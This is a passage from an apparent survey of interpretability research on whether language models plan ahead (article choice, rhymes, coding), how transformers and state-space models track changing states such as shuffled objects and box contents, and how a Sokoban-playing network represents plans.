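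A sentence can meet the forward condition without meeting the backward one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not affect the word in between.

English articles offer a small natural test of both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", and the right choice depends on how that later word sounds. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 calling for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they looked at each article separately.

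All five Qwen-3 models tested, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the 14B model did as well with "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

The small models failed even though they could work out the later word, as a companion task shows most clearly. In it, models complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb depends on the number that follows. Every model gave the right number when given the right verb, but the small ones wrote "there are 1 dog" when they had to choose the verb themselves. They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

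Hanna and Ameisen examined the successful models using transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's perceptrons with a small number of active features. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into features that promote "an". When the researchers set the planned word's features to zero in cases where a model had chosen correctly, the correct article became less likely. Multiplying those features by five in cases where a model had failed made the correct article much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

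Both effects appeared almost only when the right article was "an". The models write "a" by default, so they can get most of the "a" cases right without looking ahead. Three quarters of this test therefore provides little evidence about planning, even though the correct article always depends on the next word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature happens to resemble the output "an" and promotes it directly. They froze all the other features, so that the boosted ones could affect the output only directly. Boosting then hurt as often as it helped, which means that most of the influence passes through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, but they consider this much less plausible for "is 1", where they found similar mechanisms.

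The 4B and 8B models had the same mechanism, but it was less reliable. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded. The mechanism did not extend well to Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun. No model got more than 60% of the feminine articles right, and the researchers found few planning features to intervene on.

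### Finding a rhyme at the end of the line

Choosing an article requires planning one word ahead, while choosing a rhyme may require planning a whole line ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When they traced how the larger models did it, they found that the models mostly improvised. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that mark the approaching line break become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model retrieves the sound it has to match from there, then finds a word that fits.

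The researchers also changed the rhyme sound by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserting those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they met the forward condition. But this is weak evidence of a plan, because the altered features are on the line that the rhyme has to match. A model that used those features only when producing the rhyming word would also switch rhymes.

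The backward condition separates the two methods, and its results were mostly negative. Hanna and Ameisen took second lines written with and without the inserted rhyme, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish them while they continued to insert the new rhyme. If the altered lines had led up to that rhyme, the model should have found it more easily after them, but it did equally well after both.

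They did find hints of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active slightly before the word appeared, and seemed to produce the whole phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features while a model was continuing a children's story, it sometimes wrote phrases like "a recurring dream", whose earlier words suit the last one. Even in the 14B model, only 10% of attempts produced coherent text that contained the word and had adapted to it.

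### Information that the model does not use

Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from probes, which can find information about later words whether or not the model uses it. For example, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. With four possible animals, the probe did well on several models, reaching F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3 8B. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

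This does not prove that the model had no plan, because it could also have stored the information at other tokens. But the sentences gave little reason to suspect one. In "a small, curious fox", the words before "fox" would suit many other animals, so the model did not need to choose the fox in advance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap in rhyming. They trained probes on three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes trained on the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

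Taken alone, the probes suggest that large models generally select a rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui tested this with activation patching. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the run on the "fear" line into the run on the "fright" line, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage when they replaced the activations at every layer.

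| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, although a probe could also decode the rhyme at the newline in some of them.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the newline worked best at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of the rhymes. Patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work, so the rhyme information evidently moves from one token to the other there. The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%.

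Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28. Replacing any one head's output had no measurable effect, but replacing all five redirected 46% of the rhymes. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word, recorded what the five heads then passed to the newline, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the best single-layer result. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

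The experiment shows where the model holds the rhyme, but not that it plans the line, because Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes. Gemma-3-27B might copy the required sound to the newline and not use it until the line is about to end. It would then still be improvising, but would read the sound from the newline instead of the previous line.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

Maar and colleagues had covered similar ground a few months earlier with another method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights on ten groups of rhyming words. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they added a *steering vector* to its activations at a single token:

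steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

The averages came from 85 first lines for each rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

The two methods therefore agree about Gemma-3 27B and about the Qwen3 and Llama models. Ma and Rui also repeated their main comparison with steering vectors and found the same pattern. Size alone cannot explain why only some models use the newline, because Gemma-2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Neither group knows what sets the two Gemma models apart.

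Even Gemma-3 27B does not need the newline to rhyme. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped the second line from attending to either the newline or the first line's last word, and failed only when they blocked both. They also tried steering between "light" and "night", which have the same rhyme sound. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B, less than steering between sounds did. These models seem to carry forward a sound more than a particular word, whereas Haiku had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit".

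The studies disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues gave each model its own second lines without the first line or the last word, and asked it to finish them. Without the first line, the prompt gave no reason to rhyme. Yet all the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma-2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a natural ending. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with 1 billion or more weights plan backward.

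Differences between the tests may explain why Hanna and Ameisen found so little. They kept steering the model while it chose the last word, so the steering could have produced the rhyme regardless of the earlier words in the line. Maar and colleagues' test isolates the contribution of the line, which makes it more sensitive.

But it may also pick up the effect of a shared subject. A first line that ends in "night" or "bright" is probably about darkness or light, and a second line on the same subject will tend to end in similar words even if the model has planned nothing. The steering vector comes from lines that end in those words, so it could carry the subject along with the sound. Comparing rhyming words with unrelated meanings would help to separate the two.

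The evidence for backward planning is more consistent for articles. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models from one answer to another, for example from "elephant" to "whale", and in every model the article shifted toward the one that fit the new answer. The smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's test never wrote "an", but the prompts may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Maar and colleagues showed each model two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", while Hanna and Ameisen showed one random example, which usually contained "a".

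Maar and colleagues also checked that the planned answer was controlling the earlier word, not the reverse. In one question, someone has 7 keys and loses 4, and Gemma-3 27B normally answers that there "are 3". Steering it towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. If steering had changed only the verb, and the verb had then determined the number, typing "is" into the prompt should also have produced "1", but it never did. But the effect on this question was unusually large, and steering seldom changed the number in the other questions.

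*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a larger attempt to reproduce the Haiku result on open models. Across seven set-ups, 444 pairs and 8,640 lines, changes at the newline did not affect the rhyme. They could almost completely determine the next word, but their effect disappeared before the end of the line. The paper considers three explanations: the models may be too small to plan, since it estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times their size; its tools may have missed a plan stored in another form; or the models may choose the rhyme only when they write it. It therefore describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

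### How planning varies with the task

A single model may plan in some cases and improvise in others. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to represent a later word, and suppressing it early had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word. No feature met this test, and the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

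The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After writing the name of the list, it could close the bracket or add a comma and an instruction on how to sort. At that point, a feature for the "1" that appears later in the instruction was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket, so the program failed. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 coding tasks that the model could solve and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule for which method the model would use.

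They then tried the 24 tasks on the base version of the model, before it was trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. When it failed, it often had a plan, but for the wrong token or for two incompatible ones. The researchers infer that instruction training improves an ability to plan that the base model already has. However, the planning tasks may have been harder, and in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments the base models were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-trained versions.

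The difference between rhymes and code may come partly from the method used to look for planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* applies one method to models of the same design trained on different data. The researchers compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before the answer contained about the codes at each later token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On short path-finding problems, the activations contained more information about the second node to be chosen than about the first, as expected if the model works backwards from the goal.

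Each path-finding graph contained two correct paths and one dead end. On short problems, the activations held about seven times as much information about the correct path the model did not take as about the dead end. On longer problems, the ratio was only about 1.5. The study also covers ordinary web text, but there it measures only which earlier parts of the text inform the next token, and finds that the most recent parts matter most. It therefore does not establish how far ahead a model looks in ordinary prose. Like a probe, the method also does not show whether the model uses the information in its activations.

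A prompt can require lookahead that ordinary prose does not. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a model that has to write a sentence of a set length ending in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The prompt supplies the last word, but the model has to reach it at the right time. The model almost always hits the length exactly for sentences of up to ten words, and its median error is still under four words when the target is 24.

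### When lookahead is optional

The star-graph experiments show that training can teach a transformer to look several steps ahead, but they cannot show whether a model will do so when it has an easier option. Gemma-2-2B wrote a good rhyme for the carrot couplet with no detectable plan. Qwen-3 14B looks one word ahead to choose an article but seems to write most of a line of verse before it attends to the rhyme.

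Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes a lot of capacity to learn because each kind needs its own features. The features that lead from "accountant" to "an" don't help prepare a line for a rhyme. A model with limited capacity would then exhaust simpler improvements before learning the kinds of planning that reduce its loss most.

Teacher forcing also limits the loss from failing to plan. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of only 0.2 when the text continues "an accountant". Its loss on the article is 1.6, but it then receives the correct "an" as input, so the error doesn't affect its prediction of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when models are trained on text they have generated themselves, because a model that writes "a" too early then has to continue from its own mistake.

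A detector of planning developed on one network may therefore test the wrong position in another. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe at the newline would find the rhyme, even though the model does not use it there. Patching the newline would suggest that the model is not using a rhyme at all, when it is relying on the word just before the newline.

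## Shuffled objects: keeping track of a changing state

Many tasks require keeping track of a changing state, such as where the pieces stand after twenty chess moves or what value a variable has after a series of edits. To study how networks do this, researchers often use a task in which a series of moves rearranges a few objects and the network has to give the final order.

Suppose five objects start in the order A B C D E:

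| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2. Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3. Swap positions 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4. Swap positions 1 and 5 | D C A E B |

Each move is defined by positions rather than objects, so its effect on an object depends on the moves before it. Move 4 brings D to the front only because move 3 put D in position 5. The sequence of moves also matters, since doing move 2 before move 1 would give C A B D E instead of B C A D E. The task therefore seems to require a network to hold the objects' current order and update it after every move.

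A network doesn't have to apply the moves one at a time, because moves can be combined before the starting arrangement is known. Moves 1 and 2 together send the object in position 1 to position 3 and shift the objects in positions 2 and 3 one place to the left. Moves 3 and 4 together send the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 4, and the one in 4 to 1. A network can work out both combinations at the same time. Applying them in turn to A B C D E gives D C A E B, as before.

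A combination is itself a single rearrangement, one of the 120 that are possible with five objects, so it takes no more room to store than one move. A network can combine neighbouring moves in one layer, neighbouring pairs in the next, and then groups of four:

layers needed = log₂(number of moves), rounded up

If each layer doubles the number of moves combined so far, a network needs only seven layers for a hundred moves, compared with a hundred layers if it handles one move per layer. Saparov's networks used the same kind of doubling to search graphs.

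### How many layers tracking takes

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer of moderate width can track any system with a finite number of states in this way. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of moves. These shortcuts give the right answer for every sequence of the length they are built for, unlike the copying shortcut on the star graph.

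A network can track some systems with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The simplest is a light switch, which is on if the number of flips so far is odd. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so one attention layer can collect them all at once and the perceptron can work out whether the total is odd.

Tracking three shuffled objects takes only a little more computation. Every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation, possibly followed by a swap. At each point, the network first computes whether the number of swaps so far is odd. It then adds up the rotations, counting those that come after an odd number of swaps as backwards, and keeps the remainder after division by three. Both steps are forms of counting. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for any system that can be built from such counters and simple memory cells, each taking input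 from the ones before it. Mathematicians call these systems solvable, and they include shuffles of four objects but not of five.

To find out whether some other method could track five objects with a fixed number of layers, researchers compare networks with circuits of logic gates. They sort problems into classes by the circuits that can solve them:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The number of gates may grow with the input, but only polynomially. As well as AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use threshold gates, which switch on when at least k of their inputs are on.
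- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. It includes everything in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Combining moves in pairs requires a depth that grows with the input length, which puts shuffling in NC1.

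Five objects matter because their rearrangements can act as logic gates. An AND gate can be built from two moves, a and b, by performing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. If either move and its undoing are left out, the other move is immediately undone and nothing changes. Objects can end up out of place only if both moves are present. With five objects, a and b can be chosen so that the result is another move of the same kind, which can feed into another AND gate, and so on to any depth. With four objects or fewer, repeating the construction eventually produces moves that always cancel out. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into shuffling five objects.

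If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects over sequences of any length, NC1 and TC0 would be the same class. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, which *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) calls the standard conjecture, but nobody had proved it as of November 2026. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls even a weaker result, about threshold circuits only two layers deep, a major open problem. The AI proofs that Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* settle a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, but that one concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers.

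A proof that the classes differ may be close. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^−d) connections, with c about 2.41, to compute whether a string of n bits has an odd number of ones. Proving a bound of the same form for every c above 1, for a problem as hard as shuffling five objects, would separate the classes.

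### Why a running state may not help

A state-space model reads its input in order and updates a list of numbers, h, after each token, so it looks better suited to this task than a transformer:

h after the token = A × h before the token + B × token

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two common designs, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC0. In S4, A is the same for every token. In Mamba, A depends on the token but only multiplies each number in h by its own factor. Multiplying ordinary numbers gives the same result in any order, so these updates cannot directly express a shuffle, in which the order of the moves matters. The series of updates reduces to a sum that a circuit of fixed depth can compute.

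If A can be a full matrix that depends on the token, it can represent the shuffle itself. Merrill and colleagues built such a variant, and it learned the task with a single layer, as an ordinary recurrent network did. S4, Mamba and transformers did not learn it with a fixed number of layers.

The conclusions differ in what they assume:

| Conclusion | Assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ? |
|---|---|
| Layers that grow with the logarithm of the length are enough to track any finite system | No |
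| A fixed number of layers is enough for three or four objects | No |
| Transformers, S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 | No |
| These models cannot track five objects over sequences of any length | Yes |

Merrill and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to some familiar tasks. Five people trading coins can reproduce any shuffle of five objects, and so can a program that swaps the entries of a list. They also translate shuffles into chess moves, with each move written as its starting and ending squares.

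If the conjecture is true, the number of layers has to grow with the length of the sequence. A network can meet that requirement by combining moves in pairs, so it does not have to track the state step by step. For a sequence of known length, the theory allows several methods.

### Four methods and how to tell them apart

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated which method trained language models use in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* For most experiments, they took Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on sequences of 100 moves with three or five objects. The model had to give the objects' order after every move, so each sequence also contained shorter, easier problems. Frydenlund considers this kind of practice essential on the star graph.

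One candidate method uses parity, which is whether an arrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. The order D C A E B in the example took four swaps, so its parity is even, and any other series of swaps that produces it will also have an even number. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers, from 120 to 60 with five objects. Parity is as easy to track as the light switch, because it depends only on the number of odd moves so far.

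Li and colleagues predicted what two tests would show for each method. In the first, they trained linear probes to read the current order, and separately its parity, after each layer. In the second, they used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the first move, copying the activations at the first few positions of one layer. The further information about the first move has travelled towards the end of the sequence, the more positions they have to copy to switch the answer.

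| Method | What the probe for the order finds | What the probe for parity finds | Positions that must be copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one more move per layer | One more position solved per layer | No early success | One more per layer |
| Parallel: all moves within a few layers | All positions solved after a few layers | The same | Soon the whole sequence |
| Associative: pairs, then pairs of pairs | Twice as many positions solved per layer | No early success | Twice as many per layer |
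| Parity-associative: parity in parallel, the rest in pairs | Twice as many positions solved per layer | All positions solved after a few layers | Twice as many per layer for the rest of the answer, but soon the whole sequence for parity |

If the two first moves differ in parity, the last method should produce a distinctive error, an order with the wrong parity. By the middle layers, the network has already sent the parity to the end of the sequence, so copying part of the sequence changes the rest of the answer but not its parity.

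With both three and five objects, every model that learned the task clearly matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. The two tests always agreed on which pattern a model matched, and the predicted parity errors appeared. In the early layers of the parity-associative models, Li and colleagues also found attention heads that picked out the odd moves, but they found none in the associative models.

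For three objects, the parity-associative models' activations for the six possible orders lay at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangular face and the odd ones on the other. The models thus stored parity along one direction and the remaining three-way choice in the plane of the triangular faces. It is less clear how they update the three-way choice. The details varied between runs, and Li and colleagues suspect that the network relies partly on memorised combinations.

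Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential method, which is unsurprising because a 12-layer network that handled one move per layer would get no further than the twelfth of 100 moves. They also found no sign of the parallel method. This is more informative, because a fixed number of layers is enough for three objects, yet the models still combined moves in pairs. They caution that a network using a method must show its patterns, but that the patterns do not prove the network uses the method exactly as described.

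### The same task, different methods

Two copies of the same model could learn different methods even when only the order of their training data differed. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative methods, whether or not they had first been trained on text. Pythia models mostly learned the associative method if they had been trained on text first, and the parity-associative method if they had not. Model size had little effect on which method was learned.

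Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Parity-associative models tracked parity accurately over longer sequences than they tracked the full order. They also learned in two stages, first the parity over all 100 moves and then the rest, whereas associative models improved at both together. After 10,000 training steps, Li and colleagues could usually tell which method a model would end up with.

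The researchers could also steer which method a model learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative method, even Pythia models trained on text, which normally learn the associative method. To encourage the associative method, the researchers first trained new models to predict the next token in artificial documents made up of moves. Each document used certain moves more often, much as a text on a given topic uses certain words more often. All of these models then learned the associative method. Training models to predict completely random moves had no effect on which method they learned, so the extra training alone does not explain the result.

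This is a problem for anyone who wants to test an interpretability tool on such a network. Differences in design could explain why networks searched star graphs and trees in different ways. Here, networks can use different methods even when the task, architecture and data are the same, so the researcher has to establish each network's method separately.

### When a network tracks only part of the state

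Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that smaller transformers often learn only the easy part of the task, which is tracking the parity. They trained four-layer networks from scratch on sequences of 100 moves. The networks gave the exact order after the first few moves, but later in the sequence they got only the parity right and did no better than chance at picking among the orders that had it.

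| Objects | Chance rate (%) | Parity known, rest guessed (%) | Measured when parity was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3–33.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 8.3–8.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

These networks score twice the chance rate without keeping track of the order. On the star graph, any score reliably above chance is evidence of lookahead, but here a network can reach such a score just by counting. Zhang and Li confirmed that shuffling the earlier moves barely changed the networks' predictions. They also proved that for long random sequences, no model that ignores the order of the moves can do noticeably better than the scores in the third column.

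The easy part can be something other than parity. When the moves were limited to the 12 even rearrangements of four objects, parity was always even and could not distinguish one arrangement from another. The network learned to sort the 12 into three classes of four, another distinction that does not depend on the order of the moves. It named the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact order of the objects 24.98% of the time.

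Much longer training hardly helped. After five million updates, a network tracking four objects was reliable only for the first nine moves, although four layers could have covered 16 by combining moves in pairs. The models that Li and colleagues studied had more layers, which probably explains part of the difference in results, but Zhang and Li did not find a cause. They saw that the training signals for telling the members of a class apart largely cancelled out across examples, but changing those signals did not make the network reliable over more moves.

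### A dispute about multiplying two moves

Even a network that combines just two moves can be hard to explain. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues examined small networks trained on this task, called group multiplication, and concluded that the networks represent each move as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The same year, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts the moves into overlapping classes, called cosets, and uses them to find the answer. A 2024 paper tried to unify the two accounts with a fuller description of the weights. It tested the description by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, which worked for many of the trained networks but not all.

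Both kinds of description might fit one mechanism in a recurrent network that Zhang and Li studied. The network tracked the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, and part of its activations sorted them into 20 cosets of three. The average activations for the cosets lay roughly at the corners of a dodecahedron, a solid with 12 five-sided faces. A dodecahedron can be rotated onto itself in 60 ways, and these rotations combine in the same way as the rearrangements. Each move therefore takes one coset to another and also corresponds to a rotation, which can be written as a matrix.

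Zhang and Li then swapped these parts of the activations between two runs. The network continued from the coset it had received, so it uses these activations. But the geometry does not show whether the network computes each update as a rotation or looks up the next coset.

### Writing down each state

Transformers track objects step by step when they can write out the order after every move. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a small transformer to do this with the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. It was almost perfect on sequences with up to 100 times as many moves as the model had layers.

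At each step, the network has to combine only one move with the last order it wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that it does this mainly in the perceptrons of the last few layers. They could match 90% of the neurons in the last layer each to a particular resulting order. Such a neuron responds to many pairs of move and previous order that produce that result.

Another test checked whether the network relied on shortcuts. Each training sequence used moves from only one subset, while the test sequences mixed the subsets. A network that had learned only patterns in the moves should have failed, but this one succeeded. As with the reversed paths on the star graph, the training answers demonstrated the step-by-step method, so the result does not show what a transformer would do without such demonstrations.

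### Objects in boxes

Readers of ordinary text have to keep track of where things are, who has them and what has changed. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how language models do this without special training. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". Each text ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. The researchers worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated parts of the analysis on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

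If the model kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes, a probe should be able to recover it at the end of the text. For objects mentioned in the text, probes on CodeLlama's last token predicted the right box less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

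This is weak evidence on its own, because by the last token the model needs only one box. But Tang and colleagues also looked for updated contents at the instructions and could not find them. The model also did not seem to apply the instructions one after another in successive layers. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but both became readable in about the same layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model waits for the question and then gathers the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel. Linear probes could still have missed a more complicated record.

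To find an object that has been added to a box, the model attends from the box number in the question to earlier mentions of the same number. Attention heads pass on the object's position in the text, and later heads copy its name. The model finds the box's original contents in a similar way, though partly with different heads.

Removals are harder to handle by gathering facts, because the model has to leave out an object that the text mentions. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the object's name in the removal instruction with a tag, a signal in the activations that later makes the object less likely as an answer. When they erased the tag at the object's name, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box number had no effect. The tag the model uses therefore records that an object was removed, but not from which box. Consistent with this, an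 instruction to remove an object from one box also made the model less likely to name that object in another box.

In the original test, this shortcut always works. Each object appears in only one box, so removing it from that box and removing it from everywhere come to the same thing. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 examples of each of three situations in which the two differ, and counted how often the models wrongly left out the object:

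| Situation | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0 | 84 | 49 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 |
| The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

This tests the explanation well because the researchers predicted errors that the original examples could not have revealed. The second and third situations have clear answers, but the first is a little unfair to the models because its instruction makes no sense and could make a reader doubt where the hat was.

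Erasing the tag in CodeLlama restored the missing object in 66% of failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the model must also work out that the peach went into Box 0 after its removal. Erasing the tag does not help with that. Llama almost never failed in the third situation, so it cannot rely only on a tag that suppresses an object everywhere. Tang and colleagues also saw signs of a mechanism tied to particular boxes, but it was too weak to prevent the other errors.

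These models appear to work quite differently from those trained on shuffles. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the box instructions name the objects. After "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple is in Box 1 whatever happened before, so the model can usually rely on the last instruction that mentions it. After a shuffle instruction like "Swap positions 1 and 2", a reader can't tell where the apple is without knowing where it was before.

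*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between kinds of change, with examples from programming:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| A value set once | let x = 4 |
| A value that can be replaced | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| A value that depends on its own previous value | x = x + 5 |
| A value that depends on another variable | swap x and y |

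The box instructions mostly resemble the second kind, while shuffling five objects belongs to the fourth. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did well on the first two kinds. Their accuracy on the other two fell sharply as the sequences grew longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems.

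## Sokoban and chess: search in game-playing networks

A network that plays a board game sees the state and has to choose the moves, unlike one that tracks shuffled objects, which has to work out the state that results from moves it is given. Human players often work out what a move will lead to before making it, and researchers have looked for the same process inside networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban.

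Games are weaker tests of a network's internal strategy than toy tasks. Foresight helps a player, but nobody has proved that playing well requires it. A network without lookahead can only guess on a star graph, but nobody knows how well it could play chess with enough good rules of thumb. Evidence of lookahead therefore has to come mostly from inside the network.

### A Sokoban network with no built-in planner

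In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck. Even a box on a target can block the way for the others. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The network gained points for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing a level, and lost a little with every step. The training was model-free, meaning that the network was given neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for simulating moves. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory is laid out like the board and carries over between moves, so the network could start a plan on one move and continue it on the next.

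The network solved 99% of new levels. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%, and two ordinary networks with no memory between moves solved 96% and 92%. We can't tell from these scores which networks plan, because a deep network without memory might plan within a single forward pass or might have learned good rules of thumb.

Guez and colleagues therefore also made harder levels. They trained a small version of their network, erased its memory after every step, and kept only new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. When they made the full network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of these levels, giving it time to compute without risking a bad push, it solved about 5% more of them. A network whose memory was not laid out like the board did not improve.

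Extra time should help a network that builds a plan gradually, but also one that needs several passes to take in a complicated board, whether or not it considers future moves. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so they counted the gain from extra time as one sign of it. Later researchers had to look at the network's activations to find out whether it represents a plan.

### Reading the plan square by square

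In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of small pieces of information about individual squares, and trained linear probes to read two of these:

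- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, or that it never will
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or that it never will

Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for one square. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, so their accuracy did not come just from predicting the future from the position. Probes also given the numbers for the eight surrounding squares did little better, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

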